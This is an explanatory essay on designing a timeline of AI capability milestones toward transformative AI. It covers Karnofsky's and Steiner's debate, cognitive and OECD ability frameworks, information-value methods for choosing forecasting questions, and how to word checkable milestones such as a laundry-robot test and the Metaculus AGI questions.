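# Building a timeline of AI capabilities to mark progress toward transformative AI

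## What a capabilities timeline is and why people want one

A capabilities timeline is an ordered list of things AI systems might come to do, written in advance so that observers can mark off each item when it happens. It runs from easy tests to the point where AI transforms the world. People want one because impressions are a poor guide to how far AI has come and how far it has to go.

In debates about the future of AI, "timelines" usually means guesses at a date, so a person with "short timelines" expects very powerful AI soon. A capabilities timeline is primarily a list of capabilities. It can include dates, and most people who ask for one hope it will, but it doesn't need them.

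### Benchmarks, milestones and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A milestone is a stated task with conditions and a pass mark, so that observers can agree whether AI has met it. A benchmark alone does not set a pass mark. For a milestone, the pass mark is very often a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

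ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how these fit together. Starting in 2010, research teams competed to write software that could tell what was in a picture. The error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, according to *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). The AI Index (2019), a regular statistical report on the field, says that a method first beat human performance in 2015 and that the contest ended in 2017.

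The contest was a benchmark. "Software labels ImageNet pictures with fewer errors than people do" is nearly a milestone, but it doesn't specify which people, how much practice they had with the categories, or how many guesses each side gets. Eckersley and Nasser's table also has an entry from April 2015, with an error rate of 4.6%, labeled "withdrawn". Anyone who had used that entry to mark progress would have had to correct their timeline.

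Beating people at ImageNet showed little about AI in general. The AI Index treats ImageNet scores as a proxy for progress in one kind of image recognition, where software learns from labelled examples. Researchers kept using the images and reporting small gains after the contest closed. A timeline is meant to extend to transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition is loose, and critics dispute whether anyone could tell when AI had met it, but it is enough to show what the milestones should lead toward.

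### Karnofsky's doubt about the order

In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the obvious version of such a list would not work. He wanted to forecast the year transformative AI would arrive, and specifically had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. World population is easy to project because people can count it and it grows along a known curve. No one has a comparable measure of how transformative AI is, so Karnofsky asked whether a trend in AI's capabilities could stand in for one.

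In the most convenient case Karnofsky described, an AI system would first pass a 4th-grade science exam, meant for children aged nine or ten. Later systems would pass the 5th-grade and 6th-grade exams, then earn a PhD, publish a paper and eventually do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. If these steps came at regular intervals over decades, an observer could predict when an AI scientist would arrive long before it did. Karnofsky also described a progression through jobs that some people seem to imagine: AI replaces truck drivers and assembly-line workers first, then teachers and IT support staff, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. He thought either pattern would be convenient, but he did not think anyone could count on it.

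His evidence is that AI has already gained abilities in a different order than people do. Computers played chess at a superhuman level by 1997, but telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats was still hard enough in 2013 that the competition site Kaggle held a contest in it. A timeline based on human schooling would have reversed that order, since toddlers can tell dogs from cats and few adults play chess well.

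Karnofsky suggested two other paths that AI progress might follow. Systems might match the hardest intellectual tasks that insects can do, then those of mice, then monkeys, then humans, as they came to equal larger and larger brains. School exams would then be nearly useless as a warning, because AI might not match a 4th-grader until the very end, shortly before it matched a scientist. Or systems might do anything that a person can do in one second, then anything that a person can do in ten seconds, and so on. He expected this progression to be confusing too. One-second tasks are part of every occupation but make up the whole of hardly any, so it would be hard to say what to expect next.

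Even with humans, we can tell how far a child has progressed toward adult abilities only because we have watched so many children grow up. Karnofsky pointed out that someone who had never seen a child grow up could follow one from birth to the age of eight without guessing that the child was perhaps a third of the way to being able to start a business.

Karnofsky's post also reproduces a hypothetical chart from *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, on which a rising line of "AI impressiveness" crosses a threshold marked as transformative AI. He saw no way to define the vertical axis that experts would not fiercely dispute. He had seen one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it a minor advance.

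A passage he quotes from Cotra's report shows more clearly what such people disagree about. Some experts expected transformative AI soon, and they told her that systems could already see about as well as humans, understand written information and win at almost all strategy games. Experts who expected it late told her that systems needed far more data than people do, failed to apply what they had learned to slightly different settings, and showed little causal reasoning. Both accounts could be true of the same systems. The two groups disagreed about which facts mattered, so more test results of the same kind would probably not have led them to agree.

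I would not take this as an argument against lists as such.

If milestones can be met in any order, meeting six out of ten does not mean we are six tenths of the way to transformative AI, which makes the timeline much less useful for forecasting. Each milestone met is still a fact that people on both sides can check. For example, they could have agreed that the chess milestone was met in 1997, whatever they thought about AI's other abilities.

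Karnofsky hoped to track progress by the size and cost of AI models rather than by their capabilities. He compared this to watching a pan of water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. It shows no bubbles yet, but someone who knows that water boils at 212 can forecast them. The boiling point of water is known, but the equivalent threshold for AI has to be estimated, which was the purpose of Cotra's report. Relying mainly on that report, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. A reader who accepted those figures would have had little to track in the meantime except the growth of the models.

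### The comment that asked for a list

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, wanted more than that. He asked what a plausible capabilities timeline would look like, "such that we could mark off progress against it" (listed on the forum's page *All of Charlie Steiner's Comments + Replies*).

Steiner listed capabilities rather than jobs because AI and robotics take over only part of a job at a time, but do that part so cheaply and quickly that firms and professions have an incentive to reorganise around it. The order in which whole jobs disappear will therefore be strange and sometimes ill-defined. Stefan Schubert replied that even partial displacement is worth discussing.

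Steiner proposed starting with human-level performance on every numerical benchmark that existed at the time. His examples ranged from one he labelled "easy?", a set of primary-school test questions from the Allen Institute for AI, to one he labelled "hard?", the MineRL BASALT competition, which sets AI agents tasks in the video game Minecraft. He added that the job probably needed people more in touch with machine learning than he was.

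The proposal is practical because the tests already existed and came with scoring rules. But it is thin as a timeline, since it amounts to one large milestone, reached when AI passes the last benchmark, and a guess about which tests AI will pass early and which late. The question marks show that Steiner had no rule for placing one test above another, the gap Karnofsky had pointed to. "All current benchmarks" also means something different each year, as researchers retire old tests and write new ones, so a list of this kind has to name its tests and keep to them.

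Steiner said only that such a result would be "very impressive", and he was right not to claim more. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can score, and the most important tasks may be hard to score. A later essay, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, looks for signs that would distinguish a fast timeline from a slow one. It describes a scenario in which models achieve increasingly impressive benchmark results, but improve only on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. In that scenario, AI could achieve most of the items on Steiner's list and still be far from transformative.

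### Earlier lists

Researchers had taken up Steiner's question before. In October 2009, a group met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the broad range of intelligence found in humans. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set out the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They took their goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who held that real human-level AI would imply automating most of the tasks people do for pay.

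A technology roadmap normally runs in a single line from a known start to a desired result, but the group's members found that they didn't agree on either. So they drew a landscape whose axes are theories of child development. One axis follows Jean Piaget's four stages, from the infant who learns to reach and grasp to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children develop through speech, help from more skilled people and the tools of their culture.

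Adams and colleagues placed seven scenarios across this landscape as milestones. In one, a system must learn a wide range of video games, including games unknown to its developers, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. Another puts a robot or a virtual agent in a preschool. In a third, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same tests as children.

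The group also listed 14 broad areas of competence, among them perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and decided not to put them in order. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference, while those who worked with logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp's research programme. The group had therefore accepted half of Karnofsky's point nine years before his post, since it ordered its scenarios by a child's development but left the competences unordered. It did not set a pass mark. For video games, it proposed recording scores and the time a system took to learn, but gave no figure that would count as success.

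The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, launched a project in 2017 to measure progress in AI. EFF wanted to find out which types of AI it needed to start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety questions. Eckersley and Nasser, who built the project there, gathered published results into a public notebook organised by problem. A problem is an important category of task, such as image classification. Each problem has metrics, usually tied to a test dataset, and each metric has measurements, which are the scores that particular systems reached on particular dates.

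Some problems also have a tag comparing them with human ability. The tag "agi" marks what the majority of capable people can do, "super" what only the very best humans or whole organisations can do, and "verysuper" what neither can do at present. Eckersley and Nasser called the human standard arbitrary but familiar. Their list also included problems that had no metric, which a list made only from existing benchmarks would leave out. But the notebook depended on people to maintain it, and EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017) now opens with a notice that the project has not been updated since that year.

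The AI Index also began in 2017, and it lasted. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, complained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, and he wanted a factual way to measure the field. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) adds that even experts had a hard time tracking progress. The index followed progress toward human-level performance in areas such as speech recognition, question answering and computer vision, and it also counted papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings and media mentions. Those counts measure interest in AI and could rise even if the systems hardly improved.

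Both of the 2017 projects were mainly records of what systems had already done. Steiner was asking for a list of milestones fixed in advance, which takes more work. Someone has to choose the capabilities, including some that no current benchmark covers, and define each one precisely enough that a sceptic and an enthusiast would agree on whether a given result meets it. Measuring how far along AI is, and not just which milestones it has met, also requires a scale that covers both a reading test and a household chore. Forecasting dates depends on all of this, because a forecaster can only be right or wrong about a defined milestone.

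## Choosing which capabilities the milestones should test

Steiner's proposal to use every benchmark that existed in 2021 limited the milestones to capabilities researchers could already score. A better list needs a reason for including one ability and leaving out another. People have based their choices on how psychologists divide up human thinking, which abilities jobs require, what current AI systems can't do, and where forecasters disagree. These approaches produce quite different lists.

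### Covering human cognition

If the goal is an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, a list of human mental abilities shows what to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The faculties describe what a system can accomplish, so they apply whether or not it works like a brain.

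The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system has trained on the answers. An outside party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
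3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms. The ten percentages together form the system's cognitive profile.

A profile yields milestones with pass marks, such as "scores above the median person on all ten faculties" or the much harder "reaches the 99th percentile on all ten". Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, not just the model inside it, so a result depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

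So far this is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the accompanying announcement, added executive functions to that list and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme to score two real systems, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. It defines AGI as AI with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. The scheme is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew by analysing a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, breaks each into narrower ones, and describes tasks for these that anyone can try on an AI system by hand. Each broad ability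 is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
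| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points in about two years, with reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounting for 19 of them. The scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, meaning that neither showed it could learn something new and retain it.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but the total score depends on that choice. If long-term memory storage counted double and the other nine abilities counted for less to compensate, GPT-5 would score about 51%. If mathematics counted double instead, it would score about 62%. The score also depends on how a list divides the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into three abilities, which gives it 30% of the total, while memory is only one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues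 give speed 10% of the total, while DeepMind's researchers leave it out because it depends partly on hardware.

Adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for an ability that is missing entirely. A system with full marks everywhere except long-term memory storage, where it scored zero, would reach 90% even though it could not learn a job by doing it. Taking the lowest of the ten scores would avoid this, but both models would then get zero, which would hide all of AI's progress between 2023 and 2025. For a timeline, the ten separate scores are more useful than the total. DeepMind's profile avoids much of this problem because it has no total across faculties, although testers still have to decide how to combine the tasks within each faculty.

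Neither list covers much physical ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind. The closest they come is moving a pointer on a screen, which they count under speed. DeepMind's researchers mention movement only as one kind of output within generation.

### Covering what work requires

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers physical skills because it started from the abilities people use at work. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for not listing work tasks directly. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for anyone to take in, and most tasks need several abilities that AI may acquire at different times.

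A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped build nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 stands for problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 for performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are meant to differ in kind, not just in score. The experts then looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly and reliably, using formal tests where these existed and their own judgement otherwise.

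The table gives their placements, which they finalised in November 2024, along with an example of what the next level up would involve.

| Scale | Where the OECD placed AI | Example from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Dialogue that depends on context, including in less-resourced languages |
| Social interaction | 2 | Coordinating turn-taking at an intersection |
| Problem solving | 2 for specialised planning software; language models mixed | Science and mathematics problems put in everyday words |
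| Creativity | 3 | A humorous and personal wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Working out whether some paperwork has all its attachments |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Household tasks in changing surroundings |
| Vision | 3 | Guiding a robot through varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Setting a table for a meal |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | A hospital robot that both carries supplies and cleans |

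The placements are out of date. The one for metacognition is based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems. The scales may last longer. The OECD argues that human abilities change slowly, so levels defined by those abilities will stay meaningful as AI improves, at least until AI surpasses people in every ability.

Judging when AI has reached a new level is harder. Each level bundles several requirements, and a system can meet some of them without the others. Any current chatbot can write a wedding speech on request, for example, but level 4 on creativity also requires a system to refine its work and adapt to a changing field. On problem solving, the OECD found that language models could work with problems in everyday language, which belongs to level 3, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could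 handle. The OECD also admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A timeline could borrow the nine headings, but someone would have to turn each level into separate tasks with pass marks.

The two robotics scales are still the main reason to look at this framework. If the list covered only cognitive abilities, AI could meet every milestone before any robot could reliably set a table. Whether that matters depends on how one expects AI to transform the world. A person who expects the change to come through farms, factories and care homes needs to keep robots high on the list. They can go lower for someone who, like Karnofsky, has in mind the automation of science and technology, because much of that work is thinking.

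### Starting from what AI systems lack

A list of human abilities would include many that AI already has, so it is more useful to list only those that current systems lack and would need to become transformative. The milestone for each ability is success at a task that seems impossible without it. This avoids the common mistake of counting achievements that don't require a new ability. If a model passes twenty more exams because it has read more textbooks, it is still using an ability it already had. A single success at a task that needs lasting memory would be more significant progress.

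In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading language model, four gaps stood out:

- *Exploration.* Models wrote an answer in one pass, without drafting, testing and revising it.
- *Long-term memory.* They knew what was in their training data and in the current conversation, and they kept nothing else.
- *Insight.* They seldom, if ever, found a new and simple explanation for a complicated set of facts.
- *Robust reasoning.* They invented facts, made elementary errors and were easy to trick.

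Each gap suggests a test. Completing a software project that takes a skilled person weeks would require exploration and probably memory. Proving a theorem good enough for a competitive journal would require insight. Handling an employer's mail, including messages from strangers who try to trick the assistant into leaking secrets, would require robust reasoning.

The gap in exploration has closed most clearly. AI systems now routinely write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats that measure as saturated, meaning that the best systems are now too capable for it to measure well. No system could have reached that level by writing everything in one pass.

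In August 2026, AI systems still had a memory gap, at least in learning from experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has AI systems play a long, strategically rich board game repeatedly. They play passably from the start, but by then they had improved little or not at all with repetition. This fits the zero that GPT-5 received for memory storage a year earlier.

There is less agreement about insight. The impression at Epoch AI in August 2026 was that mathematicians saw AI's ideas so far as the kind people regularly have. But mathematics may be the field where AI has made the most progress in producing new ideas, so that judgement could soon be out of date.

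The evidence on robust reasoning is mixed. AI systems improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that they were probably not trained on. They also write software almost as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. But GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on memory retrieval, which includes not making things up.

After three years, one of the four gaps has closed, one was still open when last tested, and two are in dispute. Such a list needs regular revision, and it depends on people identifying the gaps correctly. They can only list the gaps they have noticed, and some weaknesses may become visible only when AI systems are good enough to attempt harder work. For example, the inability to learn on the job became visible once systems could do parts of a job.

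### Starting from a disagreement

One can also begin with what people disagree about and look for observations that would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, does this for AGI forecasts. Three language models did most of the drafting, while the human authors directed, checked and revised the text, so the report is more useful as a survey of known positions than as new expert judgement.

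The report is organised around cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. On capability, experts disagree about whether present methods will reach AGI if developers keep adding data and computing power. They also disagree about how fast AGI would spread through the economy (diffusion) and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level (takeoff).

Sarma and colleagues then pair the disagreements with things to watch. For capability, they suggest watching how AI does on reasoning problems unlike anything in its training data, and whether larger training runs keep producing gains. For takeoff, they suggest the share of AI research that AI itself carries out, and for diffusion, productivity figures and the depth of adoption. They also track abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking. That makes five indicators, about half the number of headings in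 each list of human abilities. Two are economic measures that a capabilities timeline would normally leave out.

Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that leading models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even so large a jump may not settle the capability crux because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, both sides expected benchmark scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether the gains carry over to new kinds of problem.

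They also warn against tying a fixed response to any indicator. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. They suggest using concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, only to prompt people to reconsider their assumptions.

Epoch AI has a broader list of nine questions and names a benchmark or a line of testing for most of them. One is whether AI can do a whole job or only parts of one, which researchers have tested by giving it real projects from freelancing sites and putting an AI agent in charge of a café. Another is whether AI is progressing in areas where it would soon have a large economic effect, such as hacking, operating a computer, or talking an inexperienced technician through a repair. Others are whether AI can do AI research,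 learn on the fly or come up with new ideas, how far its training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, how much it gains from longer thinking, and how far the weaker developers lag behind the leaders.

Benchmark scores are all correlated, which affects every method of choosing milestones. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. The cause is unresolved. Either AI companies work on every subject at once, or some general ability underlies the scores. In both cases, a tenth exam adds little information to the first nine, and a list of fifty milestones may contain far fewer than fifty separate pieces of evidence.

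### Choosing by information value

It is possible to calculate how much a milestone would tell us. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the evidence was equally likely either way and the odds don't change.

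Two hypothetical forecasters, Mara and Tom, disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Mara puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and Tom puts it at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose the milestone is that AI passes a newly written law exam by 2028. Mara and Tom both think this is 95% likely whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2040. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so if AI passes, Mara's estimate for transformative AI by 2040 stays at 80% and Tom's at 20%. Failure would surprise them both, but it wouldn't change their estimates either, because its ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1.

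Now suppose the milestone is that, by 2028, an AI system starts an unfamiliar office job and is clearly better at it after three months because of what it has learned there. Mara and Tom both think this has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2040 and a 10% chance if it isn't. Mara therefore gives the milestone a 50% chance overall (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1), and Tom gives it 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6. Mara's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 24 to 1, which is 96%, and Tom's rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which is 60%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and Mara drops to 64% and Tom to 10%. Either outcome changes both forecasts and narrows the 60-point gap between them, to 36 points if AI meets the milestone and 54 if it doesn't.

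This works only because Mara and Tom agree on what the milestone would mean. If Tom thought it had a 10% chance in either case, he could see it happen and stay at 20%. Similarly, the experts who spoke to Cotra accepted the same facts about AI but disagreed about which ones mattered.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to choose questions this way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term questions that would bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a world population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the chance of extinction. The interviewers drew these events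 as a tree, with each one raising or lowering that chance. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how their view of the risk of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is the size of the change in belief weighted by how likely the change is. An event that would change beliefs a lot therefore still scores low if almost nobody expects it. The researchers expressed this value as the share of uncertainty about extinction that answering the question would be expected to remove.

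Ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites served as a comparison. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

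The most informative question, on whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%. Two of the popular questions were classic capability milestones, and the superforecasters would learn little about extinction from either. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, scored 0.27%, and parity between human and machine intelligence scored 0.14%. Someone asking about transformative AI might rank the questions differently, so the method transfers to a capabilities timeline better than the ranking does.

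The evidence for the method is also weak. Eight people made the ratings, some in a minute or less, and they were judging small probabilities decades ahead. The popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. Above all, the scores record how people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check those expectations until the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

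A related study by the same institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that even well-chosen questions leave most of a disagreement in place. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions with a 2030 deadline that would change their minds, but neither group moved much toward the other. The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, while the sceptics would learn most from lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A list built only from one group's questions would do little to persuade the other.

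Information value also doesn't account for timing. Forecasters would learn a great deal from a mass killing by AI, but too late to prevent it. Economic indicators have the same problem to a lesser degree. Sarma and colleagues note that the dispute about how fast AGI would spread may not be settled until people can watch far more capable systems at work, and that on the shortest forecasts the most important decisions come before the evidence does. Counting only milestones that could be met while there is still time to act would avoid this problem, but early milestones tend to be weak evidence. In the study of worried and sceptical participants, the answer to one of the best 2030 questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

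## Wording a milestone and deciding whether it has been met

Mara and Tom agreed on what it would mean if an AI system became clearly better at an unfamiliar office job within three months. But they would probably still disagree in 2028 about whether it had happened, because the wording doesn't specify which jobs count, how much improvement counts as "clearly better", whether the developer may adjust the system during the three months, or who decides. If they disagree about whether the system passed, they can't use their estimates of what a pass would mean.

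A milestone has to fix eight things in advance:

- *Task:* what the system starts with and what it has to produce.
- *Pass mark:* the result that counts as success.
- *Reliability:* how many attempts the system gets and how many it may fail.
- *Human comparison group:* who the people are, how much practice they have had, and whether the system must match their average or their best.
- *Tools and help:* the harness, any internet access, and anything a person may do for the system.
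- *Cost and time:* how much the system may spend and how long it may take.
- *Novelty:* how far the test items must differ from anything the system or its developer has seen.
- *Judge:* who runs the test and who settles disputes.

### Newman's four tests

A milestone can specify all eight and still be bad. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, proposed four tests for a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should measure what people want to know about, not an easier stand-in. It should also have no degenerate solutions, meaning ways to satisfy the wording while missing the point.

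Newman wanted to escape a familiar cycle in which someone proposes a test that apparently only an intelligent machine could pass, and someone else writes a program that passes it. People then see how the program works, decide that the test never required intelligence, and look for another one. Writing milestones down in advance preserves what people thought a result would mean, although they can still change their minds later.

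A proxy task is an easily scored task used in place of the ability one cares about. Chess was a proxy for reasoning, but programs could play it well by mechanically searching through possible moves and applying some rules for evaluating positions. The bar exam is a proxy for practising law. GPT-4 passed it by drawing on a huge body of training text, although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs. Both tasks are closed, because nothing outside the chessboard affects the game and the exam booklet contains all the facts of each case. This makes them easy to score, but it also lets software succeed by methods that don't work in the real world. Newman contrasts them with self-driving cars, where progress had consistently fallen short of expectations.

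Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations produced in 1984 by a simple program called Racter. It would satisfy "an AI publishes a work of fiction", but it attracted interest only because a computer had written it. A single fluke can meet any milestone of the form "AI does this for the first time". Programs "passed" versions of the Turing test as early as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. Newman's milestone for new theorems and discoveries guards against this by requiring a result to meet the standard of a competitive journal and excluding any that editors want because an AI produced it. He would also wait for several results in different fields before concluding much.

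Real-world tasks are also hard to use as measures because they change as AI improves. Many open-source software projects keep a public list of requested fixes. Once AI can handle a certain kind of fix, people use it to clear those fixes from the list, leaving the work AI can't do. The share of listed fixes that AI can handle therefore stays near zero however capable AI becomes. The tasks on freelancing sites and in job descriptions shift in the same way. David Glazer, who commented on Newman's drafts, suggested measuring the share of completed fixes that AI had made without help. That would show, with a delay, the combined effect of the AI tools people already use, but it could not test a particular new system. Another option is to freeze the list on a given day, though the answers may later end up in training data.

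Newman applied his tests to his own proposals, and only two seemed to pass them all: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a doubtful choice because a timed exam is a proxy for mathematical research in much the same way that the bar exam is a proxy for legal practice. The laundry milestone is better but still needs work.

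### Doing the laundry, in full

In Newman's version, a robot walks into a random house and does the laundry, and it can do so consistently in several houses. "Random" means someone's actual home, which neither the robot nor its developers have seen before. The robot may have about as much help as a house-sitter, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are and any quirks of the machines. This covers the task, the novelty and the help in outline, but "several" and "consistently" could mean almost anything, and there is nothing about cost, time or judges. A checkable version might look like this:

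| Condition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Wash, dry, fold and put away a mixed load of 25 items, including a wool jumper and a shirt with a tissue in the pocket |
| Pass mark | Every item is clean, dry, undamaged and where the owner wanted it, and nothing in the house is broken |
| Reliability | Success in at least 18 of 20 homes, with one attempt in each |
| Human comparison group | 20 adults who do their own laundry, each of whom does a matching load in one of the homes beforehand |
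| Tools and help | A ten-minute talk with the owner; no remote operator, no changes to the house, no hiring a person or a laundry service |
| Cost and time | Finished within eight hours, for no more per load than a local laundry service charges, counting a share of the robot's price |
| Novelty | The organiser picks the homes at random from a pool of volunteers after the developer has frozen the software |
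| Judge | Three people with no ties to the developer inspect the loads without knowing which ones the robot did |

The particular numbers are open to argument, as long as people have the argument before the test.

Testing a robot in 20 homes is better than testing it in five because an unreliable robot is less likely to pass by luck. A robot that can do the laundry in only 70% of homes would pass a test requiring success in all five homes about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). It would pass a test requiring success in at least 18 of 20 homes about one time in 28, while a robot that succeeds in 95% of homes would pass that test more than nine times in ten. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If ten developers each entered a 70% robot in the 20-home test, or one developer entered the same robot ten times, the chance of at least one pass would be about 30%. The organiser therefore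 has to publish every attempt, and a robot that passes after earlier failures should have to pass again in new homes.

The human trial also checks that the task can be done in each home. If an ordinary adult can't finish the load because the dryer is broken, the organiser should replace that home before testing the robot. The ban on hiring people stops the robot from passing by calling a laundry service to collect the clothes. The cost limit is the most debatable condition. A robot that does the job perfectly at $5,000 a load has the capability but won't change many households, so it may be best to keep two milestones, one with the cost limit and one without.

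### The Metaculus questions

Two of the most widely quoted dates for AGI come from precisely worded questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One question is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other is about the first "general" one. Both opened in 2020, so they show how well careful wording lasts.

An early text of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four criteria, each of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

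1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where working out what "it" refers to takes common sense.
3. It scores as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
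4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system must do all this, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. The system must, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question. This was a demanding condition in 2020, but an ordinary chatbot now comes close to meeting it.

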